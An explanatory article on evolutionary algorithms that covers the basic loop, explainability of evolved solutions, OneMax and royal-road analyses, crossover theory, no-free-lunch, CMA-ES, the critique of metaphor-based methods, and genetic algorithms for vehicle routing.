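# Evolutionary algorithms as optimisers, and the solutions their designers cannot explain

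## How an evolutionary algorithm works and what it means to explain its result

Evolutionary algorithms are computer methods that search for good solutions to a problem by repeated variation and selection. The program starts with many candidate solutions, scores each one, keeps the better ones and makes new candidates by altering and combining them. It then repeats the process with the new candidates. Eiben and Schoenauer, in *Evolutionary Computing*, list university timetables and crew schedules for large companies among the uses. Eiben and Smith (2015), in *From Evolutionary Computation to the Evolution of Things*, add light-trapping structures for thin solar cells, which were far more efficient than earlier intuitive designs.

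Only some of the solutions that evolutionary algorithms find are easy to follow on inspection, and people who have to act on a result tend to care whether it is one of them. Stegherr, Heider and colleagues (2026), in *Performance and Explainability Requirements of Evolutionary Algorithms in Real-World Physics-Informed Optimization*, collected the requirements of specialists on five problems in engineering and medical imaging, and all the specialists wanted some explanation of how the results came about. The possible explanations depend on what the search does.

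### The loop

The designer first decides how to write a candidate down. Researchers call the written description the genotype and the thing it describes the phenotype. In *Evolutionary Algorithms*, Eiben and Smith (2012) give the example of the whole number 18 as a phenotype and its binary code, 10010, as the genotype. The search changes only genotypes, and the program decodes them whenever it needs the phenotypes.

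The next step is to create a starting population, usually at random. A designer can include solutions already known to be good, but a random population typically reaches the same level within a few generations, so the extra effort often has little benefit.

The fitness function then scores each candidate. If the task is to find the number with the largest square, the genotype 10010 scores 18² = 324. In practice, the score may come from a long simulation or a physical trial; one group evolved control strategies for container cranes by running them on a real crane. According to Eiben and Schoenauer, scoring accounts for 99% of the computation in most real-world problems.

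In the selection step, the program chooses the parents. Under "roulette-wheel" selection, a candidate's chance of becoming a parent is its score divided by the total score of the population. Under tournament selection, the program draws a few candidates at random and takes the best of them. Both methods usually leave weak candidates a small chance. If the program bred only from the current leaders, the population could soon cluster around a local optimum, a candidate that no small change improves, even though better ones exist elsewhere.

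Crossover makes a new genotype from parts of two parents. The program may cut both parents at one point and swap the ends, or choose each position from either parent by a coin toss. Mutation makes a random change to a single genotype, and the change has to suit the encoding. For a string of bits, the program flips a bit. For a delivery route written as an ordered list of stops, it swaps two stops, so that the route still visits every stop once.

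The population normally stays the same size, so new candidates replace old ones. Some algorithms rank parents and children together and keep the best, so the top score never falls. Others discard all the parents, so the top score sometimes falls. The loop ends when a candidate reaches a target score, the run reaches its limit on time or evaluations, scores stop improving, or the candidates become too alike for crossover to produce anything new.

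### One generation by hand

In a simple example, each candidate is a string of six bits and its score is the number of ones. The best string is 111111, so it is easy to see what each step contributes. Suppose the population is 110100 (score 3), 011011 (score 4), 100010 (score 2) and 000100 (score 1). The scores add up to 10, so on each roulette draw the four strings have chances of 30%, 40%, 20% and 10%. Suppose the draws pick the first two as parents.

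The program cuts both parents after the third bit, giving 110|100 and 011|011, and swaps the ends. The children are 110011 (score 4) and 011100 (score 3). The parents had seven ones between them and so do the children, because this kind of crossover only redistributes the parents' bits. Mutation then flips the third bit of the first child, giving 111011 (score 5). If the two children replace the two weakest strings, the scores in the new population are 3, 4, 5 and 3. The average rises from 2.5 to 3.75 in one generation, and the best score from 4 to 5.

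The mutation was lucky, because only two of the six bits in 110011 were zeros, so a random flip had a one-in-three chance of helping and a two-in-three chance of doing harm. For 111011, the chance of a helpful flip falls to one in six. Runs on much harder problems commonly show the same pattern of fast early gains followed by a long flat stretch. Mutation is needed because, if every string in a population had a zero in the third place, crossover could never put a one there.

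Real populations are larger. In a set-up that Eiben and Smith describe in their 2015 review, the population consists of 100 candidate models of a data set. The program selects 50 parents, pairs them at random and produces two children from each pair by crossover. It then mutates all 50 children and combines them with the 50 parents to form the next generation.

### Four schools

The idea is about as old as the computer. According to Eiben and Smith's 2012 chapter, Alan Turing proposed a "genetical or evolutionary search" in 1948, and Bremermann had run computer experiments on it by 1962. Three groups developed the idea separately during the 1960s.

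Ingo Rechenberg and Hans-Paul Schwefel, in Berlin, wanted to improve engineering designs that they could describe by lists of real numbers. Their first evolution strategy, as Bäck, Kononova and colleagues (2023), in *Evolutionary Algorithms for Parameter Optimization*, set it out, had one parent and one child. The child is

x′ = x + σ · N(0, I)

where x is the parent's list of numbers, N(0, I) is a list of independent random draws from a standard bell curve, and σ sets the size of the step. If the child's error is no larger than the parent's, the child takes its place. Rechenberg and Schwefel quickly found that no fixed σ would do. Their first remedy, the one-fifth rule, lengthens the steps when more than a fifth of mutations succeed and shortens them when fewer do. Later versions wrote σ into the genotype, so that the step size evolved along with the design.

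In the United States, Lawrence Fogel's evolutionary programming evolved finite-state machines, which move between a fixed set of states as symbols arrive. John Holland's genetic algorithms evolved strings of bits. John Koza's genetic programming, which followed in the early 1990s, evolves formulas or programs. It stores them as trees, which can grow or shrink, and crossover swaps a branch of one tree for a branch of another.

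| School | Usual encoding | Crossover | Mutation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evolution strategies | Lists of real numbers | Absent at first, secondary later | Adds random noise to each number |
| Evolutionary programming | Finite-state machines at first, later any form | Never | The only source of variation |
| Genetic algorithms | Strings, classically of bits | The main source of variation | Occasional flips in the background |
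| Genetic programming | Trees of varying size | The main or only source of variation | Secondary, sometimes absent |

The schools argued for years about crossover. Holland's followers thought it essential, while researchers in the Rechenberg and Fogel traditions did without it and later claimed that it could do harm. Eiben and Schoenauer report that the two sides settled on a compromise, in which crossover is useful if swapping parts makes sense for the problem at hand, and otherwise mutation alone may be enough. The schools had already merged into one field in the early 1990s.

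### Problems that offer a score and little else

*Evolutionary Algorithms and Parameter Control* (Witt, 2021) divides optimisation problems into white-box and black-box ones. In a white-box problem, the solver has the formula for the score, including its derivatives, and can use classical techniques such as gradient descent, which adjusts the parameters step by step in the direction that most reduces an error. In a black-box problem, the score comes from outside, for instance from an experiment, and the solver can learn only by trying candidates. An evolutionary algorithm can work on black-box problems because it needs only a number from each trial.

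Stegherr and colleagues give practical examples of this. In one, a robot arm draws with a pen. The pen sticks to the paper and then slips abruptly, which the physical equations model poorly, so the engineers add a small neural network of 50 to 1,500 adjustable numbers to correct them. Running the combined model forwards takes little computation, but computing a gradient through it takes a lot, because the calculation has to pass back through the whole simulation and its sudden events. In another example, a part is built from 100 to 1,000 patches of fibre composite. Each patch has two coordinates and an angle, so a layout is a list of 300 to 3,000 numbers. An engineer can compute how far any layout yields under load, but no formula gives the layout that would produce a desired stiffness.

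A population also gives some protection against local optima. A method that improves a single candidate climbs whichever hill it starts on. In the introduction to their textbook *Neuroevolution*, Risi, Tang and colleagues (2025) point out that a population can occupy several hills at once, and that crossover allows long jumps between them. The whole population can still end up on the wrong hill, however. Eiben and Smith prefer to call the algorithms "approximizers" because a user may never learn whether the best candidate found is the best there is.

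Where a specialised method exists, it usually outperforms an evolutionary algorithm. Eiben and Schoenauer judged that evolutionary search alone could not compete with established techniques for problems such as scheduling and routing, though combinations of the two did very well. Eiben and Smith report a comparison on artificial black-box problems in which mathematical programming did better when the solver could try only a few candidates, but evolutionary methods overtook it when the solver could try many.

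### Four ways to lack an explanation

A programmer can log every random draw and every score in the search, and trace any candidate back to the first generation. The string 111011, for example, got its first two bits from one parent, its last three from the other, and its third from a mutation. This history is complete, but it does not explain why 111011 is a good string. To explain that, one has to look at the string and the scoring rule.

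Most users find the second kind of answer more useful. *Feature-Based Interpretable Surrogates for Optimization* (2024) argues that people want to know why a system recommends an action more than how it arrived at the recommendation. The robot-arm specialists also cared mainly about the solution, but they wanted to know how much of the search space the algorithm had explored to help them trust its result.

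In *Evolutionary Computation and Explainable AI*, Zhou, Bacardit and colleagues (2024) define an explanation as a tool that helps people understand certain aspects of a model or algorithm. Informally, it answers the question "why?", which can be a request for several things. Someone may want the mechanism, which is how the parts of a solution produce its behaviour, or the design rationale, which is why the solution has this form and not another. When people complain that nobody can explain a result, they may mean any of four things.

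The result may only have been unexpected, and people can fully understand a result they didn't expect. For example, a navigation app might send a driver down a longer road and the driver arrives early, but can see why by looking at the traffic map. Eiben and Smith see it as an advantage of evolutionary algorithms that they are "blind to human preconceptions" and so find designs that an expert would not have tried.

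A beach stone used as a doorstop works predictably but has no design rationale. Its weight and its friction against the floor explain how it holds the door, but there is no reason for the bump on its left side, because nobody chose it. Many details of an evolved design can be like that bump. A mutation moved some part, the score did not drop, and the part stayed where it was. An engineer may later discover that the position helps or that it makes no difference, but no designer had a reason for choosing it. This is a problem for anyone who wants to modify the design and cannot tell which details matter.

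An unknown mechanism is one that exists but that people have not yet found. Farmers bred better crops and animals for millennia by choosing which ones reproduced, without understanding how traits are inherited. Geneticists worked out the mechanism much later. Nobody has fully explained how one well-known evolved circuit works. Until somebody explains an evolved device, its users know how it behaved in the conditions they tried but have little basis for predicting how it will behave in others.

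Finally, a result can be verified without being understood. Anyone can check a finished sudoku within a minute or two by confirming that every row, column and box contains each digit once. This proves that the grid is correct but does not show why the printed clues force those digits. Verification compares a solution with its specification, which may be all a user needs, but it is less help to someone who has to solve another puzzle.

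These conditions can occur together, so a device may surprise its makers, pass every test and still work by an unknown mechanism. They need different remedies, though. For example, if a device never had a design rationale, more testing will not produce one.

### Why the score does not favour readable solutions

Selection uses only a candidate's score. Eiben and Schoenauer note that the fitness function is very often the only information about the problem in the whole algorithm. Suppose the score measures how well a formula predicts some data, and the data follow y = 2x. The formulas 2x, x + x and 5x − 3x + (z − z) make the same predictions, so they have the same error and the same chance of becoming parents. A person would pick 2x at once, but selection will not favour it unless someone writes that preference into the score or into the rules for building candidates.

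The problem is made worse by the fact that 2x can be written in a few short ways and endlessly many long ones, so a search that lets formulas grow can easily end up with a long one. Researchers in genetic programming call this growth bloat. Zhou and colleagues list the usual countermeasures, including limits on size, scores that reward short descriptions, and searches that treat simplicity as a second objective beside accuracy. Practitioners' need for these measures indirectly supports the argument, which otherwise rests on how selection works.

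An evolutionary algorithm can produce readable solutions even if it doesn't select for them. Eiben and Smith cite studies in which evolved robot controllers were simpler or more efficient than engineered ones. The encoding also affects readability, since the winner has to be a short list of rules if that is all a genotype can express.

Preferring simpler solutions does not always make the result understandable, either. Zhou and colleagues argue that every problem has a minimum complexity for a given accuracy, set by the simplest model that reaches it. If that model is already too large to follow, simplifying it further makes it less accurate. A complicated result may therefore contain a simple idea that the score did not reward isolating, or it may be about as simple as the problem allows. The score is the same in both cases, so someone has to take the solution apart to find out which applies.

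## Two test problems that show when the search succeeds

To study how an evolutionary algorithm reaches its answers, researchers often use problems whose best answer they already know. The candidates are strings of bits and the scoring rule fits on one line, so mathematicians can prove how long a search takes and experimenters can see where it stalls. The simplest possible search provably does well on one well-known test problem. On another, which its inventors built to favour genetic algorithms, a genetic algorithm took ten times as long as a simple hill climber.

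### Counting ones

OneMax is the task of maximising the number of ones in a string of n bits. One search for solving it keeps a single parent string. In each trial, the program copies the parent, flips each bit of the copy with probability 1/n, and replaces the parent with the copy if the copy has at least as many ones. *Theoretical Analysis of Stochastic Search Algorithms* (2017) bounds the running time by bounding how long the search waits at each score. This is enough because the score never falls, so the search leaves each score at most once.

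Suppose the parent has i zeros left. The chance that one particular zero flips while the other n − 1 bits stay as they are is

(1/n) · (1 − 1/n)^(n−1)

The second factor never falls below 1/e, about 0.37, so this chance is at least 1/(en). Any of the i zeros could flip alone in this way, so

chance of improvement ≥ i/(en)

An event with probability p takes 1/p trials on average, so the average wait is at most en/i. In the worst case the search starts with n zeros and removes them one at a time. Adding up the waits for i = n, n − 1, …, 1 gives

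expected number of trials ≤ en · (1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/n)

For n = 100, en is about 271.8 and the sum in brackets is about 5.19, so the search needs at most about 1,410 trials on average. There are 2^100 (about 1.3 × 10^30) strings of that length.

The last few bits take most of the time. By the same bound, the first 50 zeros take at most 187 trials in total, while the last zero alone can take 272. The bound is fairly tight. *Lower Bounds from Fitness Levels Made Easy* (2021) reviews sharper results, which put the true figure at en·ln n minus a small multiple of n. Garnier, Kallel and Schoenauer gave that multiple as about 1.9 in 1999, though later researchers doubted that their proof was complete. Their estimate for n = 100 is roughly 1,060 trials.

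The search is fast because it can change the zeros to ones one at a time, in any order, and each change raises the score. It loses this advantage if the all-zeros string scores 101 and every other string still scores its number of ones. From a random start, the search will almost certainly climb to the all-ones string. It can then improve only by flipping all 100 bits in a single trial, which has a chance of one in 10^200, so guessing at random would find the all-zeros string far sooner.

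### Schemas and building blocks

OneMax needs no crossover, which John Holland's followers thought essential. Holland's argument for crossover starts from schemas, which are patterns of 0s, 1s and stars. A star stands for either bit, so `1**0` matches 1000, 1010, 1100 and 1110. White (2014), in *An Overview of Schema Theory*, defines the two measurements that matter. The order o(H) of a schema H is its number of fixed positions, and its defining length d(H) is the distance from the first fixed position to the last. The schema `1**0` has order 2 and defining length 3. A string of ℓ bits matches 2^ℓ schemas, so scoring one string gives a little evidence about all of them. Holland called this implicit parallelism.

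The schema theorem gives a lower bound on how many strings will match a schema in the next generation. Let m(H, t) be the number that match it in generation t, f(H, t) their average score and f̄(t) the average score of the population. The program uses roulette-wheel selection, crosses parents at one point with probability p_c, and flips each bit with probability p_m. Then

E[m(H, t+1)] ≥ m(H, t) · f(H, t)/f̄(t) · (1 − p_c · d(H)/(ℓ − 1)) · (1 − p_m)^o(H)

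The ratio of scores is the growth from selection. The next factor accounts for crossover cutting the schema in two, and the last accounts for mutation changing one of its fixed bits.

For example, take strings of 64 bits with p_c = 0.7 and p_m = 0.005. A block of eight adjacent ones has order 8 and defining length 7, so the two loss factors multiply to about 0.89. If the matching strings score 1.5 times the average, ten of them should become at least 13 in the next generation. A schema that fixes only the first and last bits has a defining length of 63, and its loss factors multiply to about 0.30. The bound guarantees growth only if the matching strings score more than 3.4 times the average.

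Short, low-order schemas with above-average scores therefore tend to spread. Holland called them building blocks, and according to the building-block hypothesis, a genetic algorithm works by combining them into larger ones. The theorem does not prove this. Holland's formula accounts for the damage crossover does to schemas but omits the cases in which crossover assembles one. White lists two further objections: the bound covers only one generation, and a schema's average score shifts as the population becomes less random. Riccardo Poli and others later derived exact versions of the theorem that include the constructive cases and apply over many generations. White thinks these answer the objections to the theorem, but he still finds the hypothesis too vague to prove or refute.

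### The royal road experiments

Mitchell, Forrest and Holland (1992), in *The Royal Road for Genetic Algorithms*, tested the hypothesis on a problem they made fit it as closely as they could. They divided a string of 64 bits into eight blocks of eight. Each block of all ones earned 8 points, each complete quarter of the string (two neighbouring blocks) another 16, each complete half another 32 and the whole string another 64, for a maximum of 256. Crossover should have been able to join blocks into quarters, quarters into halves and halves into the full string.

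The first results favoured crossover. With a population of 128, the genetic algorithm found the best string in 590 generations on average, against 1,022 without crossover. A hill climber, which improves a single string by small changes, never found it in the equivalent of 2,000 generations. The experimenters then removed the bonuses for pairs and halves, expecting the genetic algorithm to search more slowly without them, but it sped up to 427 generations.

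In a follow-up, Mitchell, Holland and Forrest, in *When Will a Genetic Algorithm Outperform Hill Climbing?*, used an even simpler function called R1:

R1(x) = 8 × (number of complete blocks in x)

An incomplete block scores nothing, even if it has seven ones. They compared the genetic algorithm with three hill climbers over 200 runs.

| Method | Rule for moving | Average evaluations to reach the best string |
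|---|---|---|
| Genetic algorithm | Selection, one-point crossover and mutation | 61,334 |
| Steepest-ascent hill climber | Tries every one-bit change and takes the best if it raises the score | Not found within 256,000 |
| Next-ascent hill climber | Takes the first one-bit change that raises the score | Not found within 256,000 |
| Random-mutation hill climber | Flips one random bit and keeps the change unless the score falls | 6,179 |

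The hill climbers differ mainly in how they treat ties. Mitchell and Forrest explain in *Fitness Landscapes* that the two that failed move only when the score rises. On R1 almost no single flip raises the score, so they stop and restart from another random string. The random-mutation climber accepts equal scores, so the bits of an incomplete block drift freely until all eight happen to be ones. Once a block is complete, any flip inside it lowers the score, so the climber rejects it.

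This method is simple enough to predict. The climber needs 301.2 evaluations on average to complete its first block. After that, one flip in eight falls inside the finished block and achieves nothing, so the next block takes 301.2 × 8/7 evaluations, the one after it 301.2 × 8/6, and the last one 301.2 × 8. The total is

301.2 × 8 × (1 + 1/2 + … + 1/8) ≈ 6,549

which is close to the measured 6,179. The bracket is the same kind of sum as in the OneMax bound, and it appears for the same reason: the fewer pieces are missing, the less often a random change hits one of them.

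### Hitchhiking

Mitchell and colleagues traced at least part of the genetic algorithm's trouble to an effect they called hitchhiking. Suppose one string completes its first block while its second block reads 01101001. The string scores better than most others, so selection copies it, including the four zeros in its second block. One-point crossover rarely separates neighbouring blocks. In these experiments a string had at most 1.5 expected offspring per generation, but even so, its descendants could fill a population of 128 in about twelve generations. By then nearly every string has the same second block, and crossing two identical blocks changes nothing. The population can also lose different blocks that other strings may have completed in the meantime.

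Hitchhiking also explains why the stepping stones did harm. With the bonuses, a complete pair of blocks scored 32 points and a single block scored 8, so strings with a pair took over quickly. Without the bonuses, a pair scored only 16.

The hitchhiking zeros are a small example of features without a design rationale, since none of them ever improved a score.

Mitchell and colleagues analysed an idealised genetic algorithm to find out what one could do without this problem. It draws a new random string on each trial, saves any complete blocks it finds and splices them together at once. A given block turns up in one random string out of 256, so finding all eight takes about 256 × (1 + 1/2 + … + 1/8), or roughly 700 evaluations. The formula for the hill climber gives more than nine times as many, mainly because each new random string tests all eight blocks while a single flip tests only one.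 The idealised procedure can't be used in practice because the blocks must be specified in advance. Still, it suggests that the potential advantage of crossover is real and that the ordinary genetic algorithm lost it because its strings became alike.

The three researchers then tried to recover some of that advantage. They doubled the string to 128 bits, used a population of 500, and raised the score by only 0.2 for each new level of assembly, so that no string could take over quickly. The genetic algorithm completed groups of two and four blocks much faster than the hill climber, and it reached groups of four in about twice as many runs. Neither method reached the next level within a million evaluations.

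### Where crossover provably helps

Mutation alone can complete the blocks of R1 one by one, so crossover is helpful there at best. Theorists have since found problems where crossover matters more, and the standard example is the Jump function. It resembles OneMax until only k zeros remain, but the score then drops for every string with between one and k − 1 zeros. The strings with exactly k zeros are therefore local optima, separated from the all-ones string by a gap of lower-scoring strings.

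With n = 100 and k = 3, crossing the gap by mutation requires flipping exactly the three remaining zeros in one trial, which takes about 2.65 million trials on average. Now suppose the population contains two local optima whose zeros are in six different places. If crossover picks each position from either parent by a coin toss, there is a 1 in 64 chance that the child gets a one in all six places and is therefore perfect.

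The calculation requires two parents with zeros in different positions. According to *Parent Selection Mechanisms in Elitist Crossover-Based Algorithms* (2026), proofs for Jump usually rely on mutation to spread the population over many local optima before crossover combines two of them. Some proofs concern an ordinary genetic algorithm, while others add mechanisms to create or preserve diversity. This work led to a common belief that crossover does not diversify a population and may even prevent it from diversifying.

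*Diversity-Preserving Exploitation of Crossover* (2025) points out that successful crossover usually makes the population more uniform, which leaves the next crossover fewer differences to combine. Jump avoids the worst of this difficulty because the successful crossover produces the best string and ends the run. The paper also cites proofs that crossover helps on a natural task, the closest string problem, and that it speeds up OneMax, though by less. *Many Objective Problems Where Crossover is Provably Essential* (2024) extends the results to problems with many scores to optimise at once.

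Crossover can also help without a diverse population. In one design, a single parent produces several heavily mutated copies, and the program crosses the best of them with the parent so that the child keeps only a few of the changes. This undoes much of the damage from heavy mutation. *Asymptotical Analysis of the (1+(λ,λ)) GA Escape Time from Local Optima* (2026) studies how long this method takes to leave the local optima of Jump functions.

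These proofs show that crossover needs parents that are good in different ways and a score that still rewards their good parts when they are combined. They don't establish that crossover will help on a given industrial problem, because designers of test functions can build gaps of exactly the right width.

### No free lunch

One might still hope for a search method that is better than the others on average over all problems. Wolpert and Macready (1997), in *No Free Lunch Theorems for Optimization*, proved that none exists, in a precise sense. Let X be a finite set of candidates and Y a finite set of scores. A problem is any function f that assigns a score to each candidate. An algorithm a chooses each new candidate using only the candidates and scores it has already seen, and it never tries a candidate twice. Let d be any ordered list of m scores. Then for any two algorithms a₁ and a₂,

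Σ P(d | f, m, a₁) = Σ P(d | f, m, a₂)

where P is the probability that the algorithm sees exactly the scores in d in its first m trials, and both sums run over every possible f. Any measure of success that depends only on the scores therefore has the same average for both algorithms. The theorem covers randomised algorithms too.

A case with three candidates, A, B and C, shows why. If each scores 0 or 1, there are eight possible problems. One algorithm tries A and then B. Another tries A, and then B if A scored 1 or C if A scored 0. The first algorithm fails to find a 1 in the two problems where A and B both score 0, and the second fails in the two where A and C both score 0. Each succeeds in six problems out of eight. The second algorithm uses A's score to choose its next candidate, but this doesn't help, because over all eight problems A's score carries no information about B or C.

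An algorithm that beats random search on some problems must therefore do worse than it on the rest. The search that solved OneMax but failed on the altered version is an example. Wolpert and Macready also warn that results on a few sample problems are weak evidence about any others.

Despite the theorem, some methods may work better than others on the problems people actually have. Even for strings of six bits with scores from 0 to 6, there are about 10^54 possible scoring functions, and nearly all of them look like noise. In a real design problem, a small change to a candidate usually changes its score only a little, and mutation with selection exploits that. Wolpert and Macready agree that no practitioner faces an even mix of all problems, but they argue that the person choosing the algorithm has to know what structure the problem has and choose accordingly. They also show that the theorem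 holds for some uneven mixes, such as one that contains every rearrangement of a fixed list of scores in equal measure.

The theorem also counts only distinct evaluations and ignores computing time, so a method that keeps revisiting old candidates, or that takes an hour to choose each new one, can still be worse in practice. And even when two algorithms have equal averages, one can beat the other by a wide margin on a few problems and lose narrowly on many.

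### Continuous variables and the CMA-ES

When candidates are lists of real numbers, the useful structure is often geometric. Minimising x² + 10,000y², for example, means searching a valley 100 times longer in the x direction than in the y direction. An evolution strategy with a single step size σ has to take steps short enough for the narrow y direction, so it moves slowly along x. The one-fifth rule can find the best σ, but no single σ suits both directions.

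The covariance matrix adaptation evolution strategy, or CMA-ES, learns the shape of the valley as it goes. *Maximum Likelihood-based Online Adaptation of Hyper-parameters in CMA-ES* (2014) describes it as the most popular and efficient evolution strategy. Hansen (2016), in *The CMA Evolution Strategy*, sets out the steps. In each generation the program draws λ candidates from a bell-shaped cloud:

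x = m + σ · N(0, C)

Here m is the centre of the cloud, σ is its overall size, and C is the covariance matrix, a square table of numbers that sets the cloud's shape and tilt. The program scores the candidates, ranks them and updates m, σ and C.

The new centre is a weighted average of the best μ candidates, with the most weight on the best:

m_new = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w_μx_μ

To update the shape, the program expresses each good candidate as a step from the old centre, y = (x − m)/σ. It also keeps an evolution path p, a running total of the centre's recent moves in which older moves gradually fade. In a slightly simplified form, the new matrix is

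C_new = (1 − c₁ − c_μ) · C + c₁ · ppᵀ + c_μ · (w₁y₁y₁ᵀ + … + w_μy_μy_μᵀ)

The matrix yyᵀ stretches the cloud along y, so steps like the successful ones become more likely. The learning rates c₁ and c_μ are small, on the order of 1/n² for n variables when the population is small, because one generation has too few candidates to determine the whole shape. The full version also uses the poor candidates, with negative weights.

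Because the program measures steps from the old centre, its cloud lengthens in the downhill direction on a steady slope. The selected candidates all lie on the downhill side, so their steps from the old centre are long in that direction. Their spread around the new centre is small, and Hansen shows that an algorithm using that spread instead shrinks its cloud in the direction it should be moving and can stop far from any optimum.

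For the step size, the program keeps a second path, p_σ, rescaled so that its expected length does not depend on its direction. If successive moves point the same way, the path grows long, and fewer, larger steps would have covered the same ground. If the moves cancel out, the path stays short and the steps are too large. The rule is

σ_new = σ · exp[(c_σ/d_σ) · (‖p_σ‖/E‖N(0, I)‖ − 1)]

where ‖p_σ‖ is the length of the path, E‖N(0, I)‖ is the length to expect if selection were random, and c_σ/d_σ sets the speed of the adjustment. With ten variables the expected length is about 3.08. If the actual length is 4 and c_σ/d_σ is 0.3, σ grows by about 9%.

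On the valley above, C should adapt until steps along x are about 100 times as long as steps along y, and the search then proceeds as if the valley were a round bowl. On smooth bowl-shaped problems, C approaches the inverse of the matrix of second derivatives, up to a scale factor. Experiments strongly support this, though Hansen notes that there is no rigorous proof that this is the best choice of C. C can also help to explain the result, because its long axes are directions in which the variables can change together without making the solution much worse. An engineer can therefore see which details of the design matter least.

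The CMA-ES uses only the ranking of the candidates, so replacing every score by its cube would leave the search unchanged. A candidate that ranks first by a wide margin therefore has no more effect than one that barely ranks first, whereas on the royal road the size of the bonuses made hitchhiking worse. Good step-size control also keeps the cloud of candidates from shrinking too early, but the search can still end in a local optimum.

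Hansen recommends the CMA-ES where classical methods fail because the scores are noisy or discontinuous, or have sharp bends or many local optima. On a smooth problem with available derivatives, gradient methods usually do better, and their advantage grows with the number of variables because each gradient gives the slope for all n variables, while each trial gives only one score. The program also has to estimate every separate number in the matrix C from rankings, and there are 55 of them for ten variables and about 500,000 for a thousand. Evolution strategies that train large neural networks avoid this by not using a full matrix.

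### Methods named after metaphors

The CMA-ES keeps little of its biological origin beyond the word "evolution", and its description is a short list of formulas. Many other optimisers have been presented through elaborate metaphors. Evolutionary algorithms are one family of metaheuristics, which are general search methods that can be adapted to many problems. In *Metaheuristics*, Sörensen (2013) complained of a "tsunami" of supposedly new methods based on insects, flowing water or musicians playing together. Sörensen argued that researchers were using metaphors to justify their methods as well as to inspire them, and that this threatened the field's scientific rigour.

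Other researchers came to support his criticism. Aranha, Camacho-Villalón and colleagues (2021), in *Metaphor-based metaheuristics, a call for action*, wrote that dozens of such methods had appeared over two decades. In a separate paper, Camacho-Villalón and his co-authors put the recent number in the hundreds and found that in almost all cases it was unclear whether the method contained anything new besides the metaphor.

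The usual reply is that natural processes have been a good source of ideas, and the critics accept this. Aranha and colleagues acknowledge that nature has been important in the field's history. Camacho-Villalón and his co-authors add that the designers of the early methods had a sound reason for translating a natural process into an algorithm and did it carefully, so readers could tell which concept was new and how it might help. Others defend metaphors as an aid to creativity but want authors to describe their methods mathematically before publishing them.

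This seems the right standard, and genetic algorithms have to meet it too. It took a formal test function to show that Holland's algorithm could lose good parts of solutions almost as fast as it found them. His analogy with breeding had suggested that crossover would combine those parts into better solutions.

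## Planning delivery routes with a genetic algorithm

Crossover has been more useful in delivery routing than it was on the royal road. A genetic algorithm from 2012, revised in 2020, is still among the best methods for planning routes to a few hundred customers. Unlike Holland's algorithm, it improves every child by local search before adding it to the population. Researchers call this combination of evolution and local search a memetic algorithm.

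### The problem and its size

In the capacitated vehicle routing problem, identical vehicles deliver from one depot, and each can carry Q units. Customer i needs q_i units, and driving from i to j has a cost c_ij, usually the distance. A plan is a set of routes that start and end at the depot, visit every customer exactly once and never load a vehicle beyond Q. The task is to find the plan with the lowest total cost.

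Suppose the depot is at (0,0) and the customers are A at (0,3), B at (4,3), C at (4,0) and D at (−3,0). Each customer needs 2 units and a vehicle carries 4, so a route has at most two stops. Only ten plans are possible, few enough to list by hand. With 100 customers and ten stops per route, about 17 trillion different sets of ten customers could share a vehicle, even before considering the order of the stops.

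Exact methods must prove, without listing all these routes, that none of the ones they left out would give a better plan. That becomes much harder as the number of customers grows. Wouda, Lan and Kool (2024), in *PyVRP*, judged that VRPSolver, a leading exact program, does not scale beyond a few hundred customers. The X set, the standard test collection, was published in 2014 and has 100 problems with 100 to 1,000 customers each. Researchers have so far proved the best solution for 61 of the problems.

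### Cutting one long tour into routes

Until the 2000s, researchers found it difficult to combine two route plans, because simple crossover tended to produce overloaded vehicles and badly unbalanced routes. In 2004, Christian Prins avoided this by using a single tour of all the customers, with no returns to the depot, as the genotype. A procedure called Split then cuts the tour into routes, which are the phenotype. His was the first genetic algorithm with local search to outperform tabu search, a kind of local search that was then the dominant approach.

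Take the tour A-B-C-D. The obvious way to cut it is to fill each vehicle in turn, which gives the routes AB and CD with lengths 12 and 14, or 26 in total. Split instead finds the best possible set of cuts. Let p(j) be the lowest cost of serving the first j customers in the tour, with p(0) = 0. Then

p(j) = minimum over i < j of [ p(i) + cost of one route serving customers i+1 to j ]

where the minimum includes only routes that fit in a vehicle. Split works through the tour from left to right and saves each answer for the later steps.

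| Customers served | Ways to finish | Lowest cost |
|---|---|---|
| A | A alone: 6 | 6 |
| A, B | B alone: 6 + 10 = 16; AB together: 12 | 12 |
| A, B, C | C alone: 12 + 8 = 20; BC together: 6 + 12 = 18 | 18 |
| A, B, C, D | D alone: 18 + 6 = 24; CD together: 12 + 14 = 26 | 24 |

The best cuts give the routes A, BC and D, which have a total length of 24 and need three vehicles. If the depot has only two, this tour can only be cut into AB and CD, and a variant of Split that limits the number of routes would return that plan.

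Split finds the best cuts for a given tour, but the tour itself may be poor. The best plan for these four customers is DA and BC, with a length of about 22.24. Cutting A-B-C-D can't produce this plan because D and A are at opposite ends, but cutting D-A-B-C can. In general, joining the routes of the best plan end to end gives a tour that Split will cut into an equally good plan. The algorithm can therefore search only over tours without excluding the best plan.

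The genetic algorithm has to run Split on every child, so its speed matters. The classical version tries every route that could start at each customer. Vidal (2015), in *Technical Note*, found a shortcut. Suppose the last route could start at either of two places in the tour. The difference in total cost between the two is the same wherever that route ends, as long as both fit in the vehicle. The earlier start also fills the vehicle sooner, so if it does not give a lower total cost, the algorithm can discard it for good. With this rule, computing time grows only in proportion to the number of customers. In tests on tours of up to 71,009 stops, the new version ran between 0.8 and 400 times as fast as the classical one, with the largest gains when each route had many stops.

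### Crossover and local search

*Hybrid Genetic Search for the CVRP* (Vidal, 2020) presents HGS-CVRP, a short open-source program that builds on these ideas. It starts with 100 random plans and improves each by local search. It chooses each parent by a tournament between two plans.

The program combines the parents' tours by order crossover. It copies a random stretch of the first parent into the child, then adds the remaining customers in the order they appear in the second parent, starting just after the copied stretch. For example, suppose the first parent is D-C-A-B, which Split turns into a plan of length 26, and the second is A-B-C-D, which gives a plan of length 24. The program copies C-A into the child's second and third places. It then reads the second parent from the fourth place onwards, returning to the start when it reaches the end, and skips customers the child already has.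 D goes into the child's fourth place and B into its first. The child is B-C-A-D, which Split cuts into BC and AD, the best plan. Most children are not this good, but each one visits every customer exactly once.

Local search then tries small changes to the child's routes. It moves one customer or two consecutive ones, swaps customers, reverses part of a route, or exchanges the ends of two routes. To save time, it considers only changes involving a customer and one of its 20 nearest neighbours. It keeps making changes that lower the cost until the child reaches a local optimum. The program stores the improved routes together with their long tour, so later children can inherit the improvements.

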